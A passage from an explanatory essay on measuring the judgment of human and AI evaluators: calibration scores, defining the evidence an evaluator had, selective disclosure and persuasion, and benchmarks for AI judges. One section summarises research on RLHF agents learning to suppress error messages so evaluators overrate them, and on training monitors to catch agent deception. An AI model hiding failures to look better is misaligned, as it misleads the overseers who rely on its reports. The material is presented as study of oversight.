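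*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* likewise measures each group's error against the random variation expected of a perfectly calibrated judge, but uses a much stricter threshold, with about one false alarm in 100,000. It still found errors in the length groups of the two largest datasets after the correction, because even small gaps are detectable with tens of thousands of comparisons. Researchers should therefore report the size of each gap as well as whether it exceeded the threshold.

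### How fine to make the groups

Ideally each group would contain only cases with identical evidence, but for most real work that is impossible because no two transcripts are the same. Dawid illustrates the problem using a man called Sam, whose risk of dying within a year we want to estimate from people like him. Each detail we add about Sam leaves fewer people who match, until only Sam is left.

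With 1,000 cases in one group and about half the claims true, the share of true claims has a margin of error of about 3 points. Dividing the cases into 20 equal groups raises the margin in each to about 14 points. The problem is worse when the evidence is rare, because few cases contain it. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the overconfident judge's 30-point error takes roughly 20 flagged programs, and finding those 20 means checking about 320 programs. Detecting the other judge's 2-point error on programs without a flag would take about 1,700 such programs.

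Small groups also make the loss from judgment look larger than it is. Even a perfect judge's reports will differ from the observed frequencies by chance, which adds about p(1 − p)/n to the expected squared gap in a group of n cases. For 50 flagged programs, this adds 0.0048. A researcher should subtract each group's added amount from its squared gap before adding up the gaps.

Coarse groups cause the opposite error, because gaps inside a group can cancel. If the groups come only from F, their average squared gap cannot exceed the true loss from judgment in the long run. A clear gap in a coarse group is therefore good evidence of poor judgment, but finding no gaps may only mean that the groups were too coarse. Dawid accepts this limitation, and suggests deliberately restricting a risk assessment to a few characteristics if that makes it possible to get the probabilities right.

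Regression offers a compromise when groups would be too small. Dimitriadis and Puke fit a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts, and their method allows extra variables. If the flag still helps predict bugs after the regression accounts for the judge's report, the judge has probably given the flag the wrong weight, although a curved relationship between reports and outcomes could produce the same result. Dimitriadis and Puke prefer a straight line because more flexible methods can fit the noise and make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated.

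Training a predictor to pass these checks also takes more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the permitted calibration error takes about four times as many examples for ordinary calibration, but about eight times as many for multicalibration when the number of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks. When the number of groups is fixed, multicalibration also takes about four times as many.

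### When honest reports look worse

On finite samples, ECE can also reward an evaluator for hiding what they know. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest evaluator who knows them all reports a different number for each case. Each report is then compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 1/3 however many cases there are. An evaluator who reports 50% every time gets an ECE close to zero.

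Researchers usually avoid such extreme results by sorting reports into bins, such as 30–40%, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 cases and ten bins across that range, the honest evaluator's expected error is about 0.039, compared with 0.013 for the one who always says 50%. The choice of bins can also change which evaluator looks better. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of an image classifier and found that the relationship between accuracy and measured calibration reversed when they used 2,000 bins instead of 5.

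Hartline and colleagues responded with a measure that honest reports minimize in expectation. For each threshold between 0 and 1, it divides the cases into those with reports below the threshold and the rest, adds up the differences between report and outcome in each group, and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², where T is the number of cases, and averages over all thresholds. The expected result is the same error calculated with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, plus a term that depends only on those probabilities. Honest reports make the first term zero, and changing the reports can't affect the second. Binned ECE lacks this property because an evaluator can reduce the noise by changing its reports so that cases fall into fewer bins.

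The new measure is still a measure of ordinary calibration. Over many programs it approaches zero for the judge who always says 10% and about 0.00035 for the overconfident judge, so the judge with the larger loss from judgment gets the better score. Lu and colleagues proved that, on randomly drawn cases, a more informative calibrated predictor has an expected error under measures of this type no larger than that of a less informative calibrated one. But the advantage shrinks as cases accumulate. For T programs, the expected error is 0.084/T for ideal use of the flag and 0.09/T for always saying 10%.

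The guarantee of honesty also requires the outcomes to be independent and hidden until the evaluator has made all its reports. Suppose an evaluator says 50% for 100 coin-toss claims, learns that 55 were true, and then gets 100 claims it knows are false. If it says 50% for ten of these and 0% for the rest, 55 of its 110 claims at 50% are true, and its calibration is perfect. Gokul and colleagues proved that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated evaluators can be exactly truthful, although some come very close. Withholding the answers until the evaluator has finished is therefore safer.

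Grouping by evidence removes much of the incentive to misreport. Hartline and colleagues show that a squared error is truthful if the groups depend on the cases and not on the reports, because the evaluator can't move a case to another group by changing its reported probability. Groups chosen in advance from the evidence meet this condition, as long as the researcher doesn't subdivide them by report afterwards. An evaluator could still do equally well on this check by giving every case in a group the group's average probability, so the Brier score is also needed to reward finer distinctions.

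## What counts as information the evaluator had

The three-part split and the calibration check by group both start from F, the evaluator's evidence set. Ben's F was easy to write down because it was eleven pages of a bridge report. F is harder to define when an evaluator can't make out something on the page, sees only what an advocate picked, leaves a file unopened, or already knows the answer. Changing what counts as part of F changes how much of the evaluator's score is attributed to missing evidence and how much to poor judgment, but the total score stays the same.

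### Shown but not perceived

Suppose page 12 of Ana's copy was printed so faintly that she could barely read the test date. If F includes everything on the page, she made an error of judgment. If F includes only what she could read, she lacked evidence, so a course on bridge inspection won't help her.

AI judges that look at images raise the same problem. Such a judge might receive a bar chart and a written answer about it, and score the answer. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) examined a test of whether these judges use the image at all. Take an answer that wrongly calls the tallest bar blue. The tester leaves the answer alone, edits the chart so that the tallest bar really is blue, and sees whether the verdict changes. Some verdicts change for no good reason, so the tester also re-encodes the original image without altering its content and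 counts any changes as noise. The verdict grounding score, or VGS, is

VGS = (share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change after re-encoding)

A judge who ignores the image gets a VGS of 0, but so does one who reads the original chart perfectly and misses the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore pair VGS with a detection score that uses only the original image. The judge rates a correct answer and a copy of it with one false visual claim, and the detection score is how often the correct answer gets the higher rating. A judge who ignores the image should rate the correct answer higher at most half the time, provided the wording doesn't reveal which answer is correct.

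The two scores together give an estimate of how many edits the judge missed. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of one detail matches the answer's claim.
2. The text alone gives no reason to prefer either answer, and the judge scores both on the same basis.
3. A judge who misreads the original never misreads it as the particular false value in the answer.

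Let a be the share of original images on which the judge reads the detail correctly, and b the share of edited images. Under assumptions 1 and 2, the judge prefers the correct answer exactly when it reads the original correctly, so the detection score equals a. Under 1 and 3, its verdict on the false answer changes exactly when it reads the edited image correctly, so the share of changed verdicts equals b. Hence

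a − b = detection score − VGS − noise

Khanbayov and Kurban call this the edit-miss rate, though strictly it is a net figure. A judge could miss some edits and still have a rate near zero by reading other edited images better than the originals.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. On the two larger datasets, with about 100 items each, VGS was below the detection score for every judge, by 0.32 on average. The identity implies that the typical judge acted on only about 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read. Assumption 3 fails for one of those two datasets, because its details are yes-or-no and so have only one possible wrong value. They had also seen the pattern before they derived the explanation, so they wrote down a prediction for a tenth judge before querying it. That judge's VGS was lower than its detection score on all four datasets.

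The most extreme result came from the judge Llama-3.2-Vision, on 22 items that show a US map with one state highlighted and ask for that state's capital. Its detection score was 1.00, its VGS was 0.00 and its noise was zero. Judges given only the text detected at most 64% of the errors on these items, and at that rate a judge would get all 22 right about once in 18,000 attempts. Llama-3.2-Vision therefore probably used the map, though an auditor who saw only the VGS would conclude that it did not.

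The identity implies that this judge missed every edit, which is doubtful too. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off that turned them into verdicts. When Khanbayov and Kurban asked it to read the detail directly, its accuracy differed from its detection score by 0.86, although the assumptions require the two to match. The zero therefore comes mostly from the cut-off, and this judge's edit-miss rate isn't reliable.

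Even where the assumptions hold, a judge may miss an edit because it never perceived the change, or because it perceived the change but discounted it, having expected something else. If poor visibility were the main cause, judges should notice larger edits more often. Khanbayov and Kurban tested four judges on bar charts, varying the size of the change, and found no such trend in three of them and a nearly flat curve for the fourth.

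It is possible to keep the two explanations apart without settling which of them is "judgment". Let R be what the judge extracted from the evidence, and pR the best verdict given R. If the report depends only on R, and R depends only on F and unrelated noise, the loss from judgment splits again:

E[(pF − q)²] = E[(pF − pR)²] + E[(pR − q)²]

The first part is the loss in reading the evidence, and the second is the loss in using it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) calls the first part receiver loss and divides the second into the loss from updating beliefs wrongly and the loss from choosing the wrong response given those beliefs.

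It is safest to define F as the material as delivered and to report receiver loss separately. Ana's faint page then counts as a reading problem, and the town sends her a better copy. Asking evaluators to read out the crucial detail before they give a verdict helps measure receiver loss. This definition of F is strict, because it treats a long proof as conclusive evidence for its theorem even if the judge could never finish checking it.

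### Chosen by an interested party

A judge starts with even odds on whether an answer is right. Five passages are relevant, and each supports the answer with probability 0.7 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, independently of the others. A consultant who wants the judge to accept the answer reads all five and shows the judge one supporting passage if there is one.

The consultant nearly always has a supporting passage to show. At least one passage supports the answer with probability 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998 if the answer is right, and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 if it is wrong. The judge's best estimate that the answer is right is therefore 0.998/(0.998 + 0.832), or about 54.5%. A judge who treats the passage shown as a random draw will instead report 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3), or 70%.

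The words are the same either way, so F must include how the passage reached the judge. Formal models of persuasion usually assume that it does. In the models that Little (2023) surveys, a rational audience understands the speaker's strategy and allows for it.

Ignoring how a passage was selected can lead to a worse score than ignoring the passage itself. A judge who reports 70% after seeing a passage and 50% after seeing none has an expected Brier score of 0.270, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the full evidence G is all five passages, 0.121 of the 0.270 comes from remaining uncertainty, 0.107 from missing evidence and 0.042 from poor judgment. A judge who allows for the selection avoids only the last part and scores 0.228. Even this judge would do better with a single passage drawn at random, scoring 0.21.

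The 70% counts as poor judgment only if the judge knew, or should have known, how the consultant chose the passage. A judge who thinks a random draw and a deliberate choice equally likely should report 60%. If the consultant deliberately chose from 20 passages instead of five, one supporting passage would be almost no evidence, and the best verdict would be 50.02%.

The best verdict changes if there is also an opponent who shows a contrary passage whenever one exists. If the opponent stays silent, all five passages must support the answer, and the best verdict rises to 0.7⁵/(0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), about 98.6%. If the opponent shows a contrary passage, the best verdict returns to 50%, because a mixture of supporting and contrary passages is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong. A transcript therefore leaves out evidence if it doesn't record that an opponent searched all five passages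 and could have spoken.

| How the judge came to see one supporting passage | Best verdict |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 70% |
| Consultant allowed to show one passage | 54.5% |
| Same consultant, and the opponent finds nothing to show | 98.6% |
| Same consultant, and the opponent shows a contrary passage | 50% |
| Consultant free to show every supporting passage, but who shows only one | 7.3% |

The last row comes from an argument that economists call unraveling. A consultant with three supporting passages would gain by showing all three. A judge who knows that there are five passages, and that the consultant could have shown more, should therefore treat every withheld passage as contrary. If the consultant shows only one supporting passage, the judge counts the other four as contrary, which gives 7.3%. The consultant's best policy against such a judge is to show every passage that helps,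 so the judge ends up knowing what all five contain.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when a judge can learn the truth from interested parties whose evidence the judge can verify. A judge who understands what the interested party wants and what it could have proved may not need a second party. A less sophisticated judge can still get the truth from competing parties if their interests are opposed enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica say that full disclosure requires that, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known.

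That party must also be able to prove them. If four of the five passages support the answer, the full evidence justifies 92.7% confidence in it. But when each side may show only one passage, the consultant can't prove that there are four, and the judge stays at 50%. The judge stays at 50% whenever the passages are mixed, which is 83% of cases. Overall, a judge who reasons perfectly scores 0.2098 with both parties, almost the same as with one random passage.

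Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding parties can even leave the judge worse off. When disclosure is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose.

An interested party can also influence what evidence exists. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, so the judge convicts all 60%.

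This judge understands exactly what the prosecutor is doing and has no loss from judgment, yet half of the convictions are wrong. The judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if there had been no investigation and every defendant had gone free. The Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.15 because the judge now knows which 40% of defendants are certainly innocent. The remaining 0.15 is entirely due to missing evidence, since a more thorough investigation would have removed it.

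### Available but not sought

Evaluators often choose what to look at. An AI judge may have a search tool, and an auditor may be free to open any file in an enormous log. If F includes everything the evaluator could have looked at, every unopened file counts against the evaluator's judgment, even if reading them all would take years. But an evaluator who opens no files and reports the base rate looks faultless if F includes only the opened files.

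It is better to judge the verdict separately from the decision to stop looking for information, and to judge each by what the evaluator knew at the time. Stopping is reasonable when the expected benefit of more reading doesn't justify the time and effort it would take.

Suppose the judge can read the five passages in random order, without a consultant, and each passage read adds a penalty of 0.01 to their Brier score. After one supporting passage, the best verdict is 70%, with an expected score of 0.21 before penalties. Reading a second passage would lower that to 0.181 on average. This improvement of 0.029 is nearly three times the penalty, so a judge who stops after one passage has made a mistake, even though 70% is the right report for what they have read.

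After three supporting passages the best verdict is 92.7%, and the judge should stop there because a fourth would improve the expected score by only 0.003. If the two unread passages turn out to contradict the first three, the full evidence supports only 70%, but the judge was unlucky and did not judge poorly. If each passage read took 0.05 off the score, the judge should read none, because even the first would improve the expected score by only 0.04.

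Looking only one step ahead can mislead a judge who has to answer yes or no. If the judge is 70% confident in "yes", one more passage gives no reason to change the answer, because even a contrary passage would only make the odds even. One more passage therefore wouldn't improve the judge's accuracy, but two more would raise it from 70% to 78.4%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of examining evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in a model of persuasion, make the cost of a piece of evidence proportional to the uncertainty it is expected to remove. This assumption is mathematically convenient but fits document review badly, since a long irrelevant log takes as much time to read as a long decisive one. Whoever commissions the evaluation has to decide how much time an improvement in accuracy is worth, and should tell the evaluator. Otherwise a judge who stops early, as some debate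 experiments allow, may only have guessed that speed mattered more than accuracy.

### Known beforehand

Evaluators also bring background knowledge, most simply the base rate. With even prior odds, one randomly drawn supporting passage justifies 70% confidence that an answer is right. If only one answer in ten is right, the same passage justifies about 21%. An evaluator who was never told the base rate and assumes even odds will be badly overconfident, but whoever withheld the base rate is at fault.

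Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often overlook this. They reviewed 46 studies of people making decisions with AI predictions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in the decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined study in which people use an AI model's prediction to decide whether to book a flight. Participants learn the model's overall accuracy and a confidence figure for each flight, but not how often flights are delayed. The confidence figure isn't the probability of a delay given that the model has predicted one. When participants follow bad advice, the study's researchers report over-reliance on AI, although even an ideal reasoner couldn't have known when to trust the model. Hullman and colleagues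 call the effect of differing starting beliefs "prior loss."

For an AI judge, background knowledge includes whatever the model memorized in training. If a judge has memorized the answers to 30% of a benchmark's questions, and the evidence supplied allows 70% accuracy on the rest, the judge can reach 79% overall. Like the judge who secretly knew each program's type, it would seem more accurate than the recorded evidence allows.

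Khanbayov and Kurban ran into this problem with their map questions. In the first version, the written answer named the highlighted state and then gave the wrong capital, such as Denver for Wyoming. Judges who received no image caught nearly every error, even after Khanbayov and Kurban removed the state's name from both the answer and the question. The judges had seemed to rely on their knowledge of US geography, but the false capital was almost never one of the question's four options, so they could reject it without that knowledge. Fixing this cut the dataset from 48 items to 22 and lowered the text-only judges' scores to between 36% and 64%. The early results therefore show that the judges didn't need the map, but not that they relied on memory.

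F includes what the evaluator already knows, since the evaluator can use it. Two judges with identical documents may therefore have different evidence sets, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. Running each judge without the documents gives a rough measure of the relevant knowledge it already had. The measure is rough because a model may recall a fact under one prompt and not another, and such a fact is like the date on Ana's faint page.

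### When a rational evaluator rewards concealment

In RLHF, gaps in the evaluator's evidence affect how the AI system learns to behave. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted it. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the silent log to one with an error message, and training on that preference teaches the agent to hide errors.

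Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent does worse work to avoid being underestimated. For example, it might fill the log with details the evaluator doesn't want, because a suspicious evaluator would otherwise assume it had skipped the job.

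They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of the two must occur whenever training on such feedback leads to a policy worse than the best one. For any policy, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals how good the policy looks minus how good it is. The trained policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is actually worse, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

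In another of their examples, the feedback still favors hiding even though the evaluator reasons perfectly from the log, whereas the evaluator of the silent log may have been too trusting. In a version with simple numbers, half of an agent's jobs arrive damaged, and the damage subtracts 3 points whatever the agent does. The other half arrive sound and earn 1 point. On a damaged job the agent can make a repair worth 1 point, but the repair leaves an entry in the log that reveals the damage. If the agent skips the repair, the log looks just like that of a sound job.

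The evaluator initially believes that agents skip the repair half the time. It therefore expects two thirds of clean logs to come from sound jobs and one third from damaged ones, so it values a clean log at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3), or about −0.33 points. It values a log with a repair at −2. These are the best estimates the logs allow, but an agent trained on them learns to skip every repair, even though a damaged job is worth −2 with the repair and −3 without it.

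Suppose the evaluator learns that the agent now always skips. Half of the clean logs come from damaged jobs, so the right estimate for a clean log falls to −1, which is still higher than −2. The evaluator would pass a calibration check within each group of identical logs, but the feedback would still reward concealment.

Lang and colleagues show that knowing the agent's policy helps when the evaluator judges whole policies. The average estimate for each policy then equals its true average, which in this example is −1 for always skipping and −0.5 for always repairing. They consider such complete knowledge unrealistic. Showing the evaluator the state in which each job arrived would be simpler. They also suggest combining a few labor-intensive evaluations of everything the agent did with many easier ones of the partial record.

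Even an assistant that is supposed to be helping can reduce what the evaluator sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) calls an assistant's action observation-interfering if another available action would have given the person a more informative signal. The definition doesn't refer to how well the person reasons, so the loss it describes is entirely one of missing evidence.

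Another remedy is for developers to leave the evidence as it is and change how they interpret the feedback in training. If they know what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, they can attribute the feedback to the events the evaluator believed had happened instead of the actual ones. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four small test cases. Ordinary training led to a suboptimal action in all four. Training that allowed for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best action in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. When two outcomes always produce the same log, even unlimited feedback reveals only their average value, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is.

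Writing down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is also unrealistic. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modeling beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment they cite, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could still learn from their approval that grasping is good.

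The model covers both evaluators who lack evidence and those who have all of it but misread it, because the correction depends only on what the evaluator believes, not on why. The cause still matters for improving the evaluator's future judgments. The work is theoretical, and no experiment has yet tested its proposal to use AI models to represent people's beliefs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which isn't practical for open-ended tasks. They train a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did and point out deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation against the record, rewards the monitor for accurate ones and penalizes the agent. In role-playing tasks, this reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative they tested.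 The monitor no longer lacks evidence, but the outcome depends on the verifier's judgment. Their proof that honest behavior prevails holds even if the verifier makes some mistakes, as long as its average error on any case is less than half the reward for a correct accusation and the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving.

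## Estimating the best verdict the evidence allowed

Measuring the loss from judgment requires pF, the best verdict on the evidence. So far we have either taken pF from a table or counted outcomes among cases with identical evidence, but most real evaluations allow neither. An experimenter who built the task can calculate pF exactly. If someone recorded the evidence but nobody knows the probabilities, other readers of the record can show that the judge could have done better, but seldom how much better. Without a record, we can only test whether the judge's reports are consistent with good use of some set of evidence.

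### When the experimenter built the task

In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) worked out the calculation for experiments in which people make decisions from charts. They imagine running each experiment twice, once with real participants and once with an ideal participant who knows how the experimenter generated the cases.

In one example, a participant uses a temperature forecast to decide whether to salt a parking lot. The participant loses 10 points for salting if it doesn't freeze, and 100 points for not salting if it does. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, which makes the chance of frost 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. If p is the chance of frost, salting has the lower expected loss when 100p is more than 10(1 − p), so the ideal participant salts whenever p is above 1/11,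 or about 9%.

Someone who knows only that it freezes on 8% of nights should never salt, and scores −7.96 on average. Wu and colleagues call this score the rational baseline. An ideal participant who sees the whole forecast salts when the standard deviation is 4 or 5 and averages −5.69, which is the rational benchmark. The difference of 2.27 points is the value of the information, the most anyone could gain from the chart. A chart that shows only the expected temperature is worthless here because it shows 5°C every night. Participants who receive that chart cannot gain the 2.27 points, however well they reason, because it omits the standard deviation.

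The baseline is a stricter comparison than guessing. Someone who decides whether to salt by tossing a coin scores −8.58, so a participant who scores −8.3 does better than chance but could have done better still without looking at the chart. Participants may also have little incentive to look at it. If they earn $1 per night plus one cent per point, ideal use of the chart raises their average pay from 92.0 to 94.3 cents.

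To find out where a participant went wrong, Wu and colleagues calculate one more score. They imagine someone who sees only the participant's choices, knows how often it froze after each choice, and responds as well as possible. The gap between the benchmark and this calibrated score is the belief loss, which arises when the participant's choices don't distinguish nights that differ in risk. The gap between the calibrated score and the participant's own score is the optimization loss. Wu and colleagues divide both by the value of the information. Here are four possible participants:

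| Salts when the standard deviation is | Score | Calibrated score | Belief loss | Optimization loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | −5.69 | −5.69 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 only | −6.09 | −6.09 | 18% | 0% |
| 2 or 3 | −11.48 | −5.69 | 0% | 255% |
| Any value | −9.20 | −7.96 | 100% | 55% |

The participant who salts at 2 or 3 has the worst score but separates risky nights from safe ones perfectly, only the wrong way round. A one-sentence explanation of the chart might correct this. The participant who always salts has a better score, but their choices give no sign that they looked at the chart.

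The participant who salts only at 5 is harder to diagnose. Perhaps they can't tell a standard deviation of 4 from one of 3, or perhaps they can but wait for too high a risk before salting. Their yes-or-no choices would be the same in either case, so Wu and colleagues recommend asking for probabilities. When the judge reports probabilities and is scored with the Brier score, the belief loss (before the division) is the grouping loss from the section on calibration, and the optimization loss is Murphy's reliability term.

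The ideal participant salts even on some nights when frost is unlikely, because failing to salt before a frost is much worse than salting unnecessarily. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is the more probable diagnosis. Counting how often the doctor's working diagnosis was correct would penalize this decision.

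### Four losses, and tasks with no right answer

Hullman and colleagues divide the participant's errors more finely, into the four losses from the last section. In the parking-lot task, a participant who wrongly thinks it freezes on 1% of nights has a prior loss. One who misreads the width of the forecast has a receiver loss. One who reads the width correctly but draws the wrong chance of frost from it has an updating loss. One who correctly puts the chance of frost at 11% but still doesn't salt has an optimization loss.

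These categories don't exactly match those of Wu and colleagues. The participant who reads the chart backwards has a receiver loss in the four-way scheme, but the two-way calculation counts it as optimization loss because the choices still carry the information. Telling the four losses apart usually takes extra questions. An experimenter could ask how often it freezes, what the chart shows, how likely frost is tonight, and finally whether to salt. Even so, a participant who misunderstood the instructions could show any of the four losses.

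The calculation also requires a task that has a best answer. Hullman and colleagues describe an imagined study of election forecasts in which participants see a forecast and decide whether to vote for their assigned candidate. Voting is free, and participants earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. People who saw an animated forecast adjusted their voting more to the closeness of the race, and the researchers in the imagined study conclude that animation leads to better decisions. But they draw the winner from the forecast model, so a participant's vote doesn't affect the payment. Every pattern of voting earns the same, so there is no best verdict to compare participants' choices with.

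The problem is milder when participants learn the base rate from examples. The ideal participant should then learn it from the same examples. If each participant in the parking-lot task first saw the outcomes of 20 past nights, about 19% of them would see no frost at all. Comparing those people with someone who knows the true rate of 8% would mean blaming them for an unlucky sample. Feedback after each case has a similar effect, because it gives participants more evidence.

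### When someone recorded the evidence

Outside the laboratory, we may have everything the judge read and still not know what probability it supported. We can, however, give the same record to another reader and compare their scores. No reader limited to F can beat pF on average, so if the judge has a Brier score of 0.20 and the other reader gets 0.17, the judge lost at least 0.03 through poor judgment. If the other reader gets 0.22, we have learned nothing about the judge. Even if every other reader does worse, that doesn't prove the judge was ideal. If we try twenty readers and keep the best, we have to score that one again on new cases, since it probably won partly by luck.

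The other reader can be a statistical model fitted to past cases. Suppose we estimate the bug rate among flagged programs from 50 past cases and use it to predict new ones. Sampling error makes our prediction 0.0048 worse, on average, than predicting the true rate of 40%. The judge who reports 70% does 0.09 worse than the true rate, so comparing the judge with our prediction understates the loss, giving 0.0852 on average. Comparing the judge with the bug frequency in the original 50 cases, on those same cases, overstates it, giving 0.0948 on average. The two comparisons together give a range that should contain the true loss if the sample is large enough.

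In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) use a fitted model to find which evidence a judge failed to use. They treat the judge's report as evidence and calculate how much better an ideal reader could do with both the report and some recorded feature of the case than with the report alone. If the feature adds nothing, either the judge has already used it or it was never informative. For the judge who reports 10% for every program, adding the flag improves the Brier score by 0.006. For the judge who reports 70% for flagged programs, it adds nothing, because the flag can already be inferred from the report. The method therefore does not detect overconfidence when the judge has used the evidence but given it too much weight.

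They tried the method on an earlier experiment in which people watched videos and gave the probability that each was a deepfake. The data included seven hand-labeled features, such as blurriness, darkness and whether a face flickered. Of these, flickering would have added the most to the viewers' reports and the least to those of a computer-vision model that judged the same videos. The viewers could see the flickering but made too little use of it. Seeing the model's prediction helped, but they still used flickering much less well than the model did.

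Some features are informative only together. For example, if an answer is correct when exactly one of two switches is on, neither switch alone helps predict whether the answer is correct. Guo and colleagues allow for this by averaging each feature's contribution over every combination of the other features, a method known as the Shapley value. They can't allow for features that nobody recorded, and seven labels describe only a little of what is in a video, so the unused value they find is a minimum. Conversely, if adding the judge's report improves predictions that already use every recorded feature, the judge knew something that wasn't recorded.

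### Giving the record to fresh readers

People or AI models can read material that a fitted model can't, such as a long transcript. If two readers have the same evidence and report 60% and 90%, at least one of them is wrong about what it supports. Whatever the best verdict is, their average loss from judgment is at least a quarter of the squared difference between their reports, or 0.0225, and we can calculate this without knowing the outcome. Agreement is weaker evidence about their accuracy because both readers may have made the same mistake.

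Fresh readers can also show whether a benchmark's answer key depends on evidence the judge never had. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can recognize sound research proposals. Its original labels come from reviews of finished papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A model that reads only the proposal could disagree with those labels because it hasn't seen the results. The benchmark therefore includes a subset of proposals that experts labeled from the proposals alone.

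The model LLaMA-3.3-70B correctly classified all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, according to the experts' labels. With a more aggressive prompt, it correctly classified 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones. The proposals were the same under both prompts, so the model had been missing flaws that it had the evidence to find.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared people and AI models on 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher, who reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested by August 2026, agreed 60% of the time.

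Poor judgment by the models may not explain the whole 17-point gap between them and the researchers in *TASTE*. Both read the same proposals and, in the main comparison, had the same scoring instructions. But the models worked alone throughout, while the researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. When a reader raised this on the forum LessWrong, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have conferred.

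A colleague's remarks can supply evidence as well as correct mistakes. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17%, somebody had misread a proposal. In another 9%, somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work, which is a lack of evidence. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there may be no fact about who was right.

The models' task also differed, because in the main comparison they had to predict which proposal a particular researcher had preferred. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own preferences instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60% but Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. Even the 77% is uncertain, because for many of the pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. Using only researchers who had scored both gives 83% but covers just 50 of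 the 92 pairs.

Comparing a model with itself avoids most of these problems. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. It read the same material both times, so the 12-point difference came from worse judgment at low effort. The size of that difference is very uncertain, however, because the test had only 92 pairs.

On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question, the models did 17 points better when they could not see the question, whereas an ideal reader would never do better with less material. Readers were instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models apparently did anyway.

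### When the fresh reader knows too much

A stronger AI model used as the fresh reader may bring knowledge the judge didn't have. Suppose the evidence supports exactly 60% confidence in each claim, so the best possible Brier score is 0.24. A stronger model that remembers the answers to a quarter of the claims will score 0.18. A judge that used the evidence perfectly would still score 0.24, and the 0.06 gap would look like poor judgment.

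The danger is greatest with past events. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, asked a language model whether the US government would announce a suspension of its 50% tariffs on Indian goods before March 1, 2026. The model could read only news published by January 15. We can't use a model trained the following summer to judge how well the first one used that news, because the later model's training data may include the outcome.

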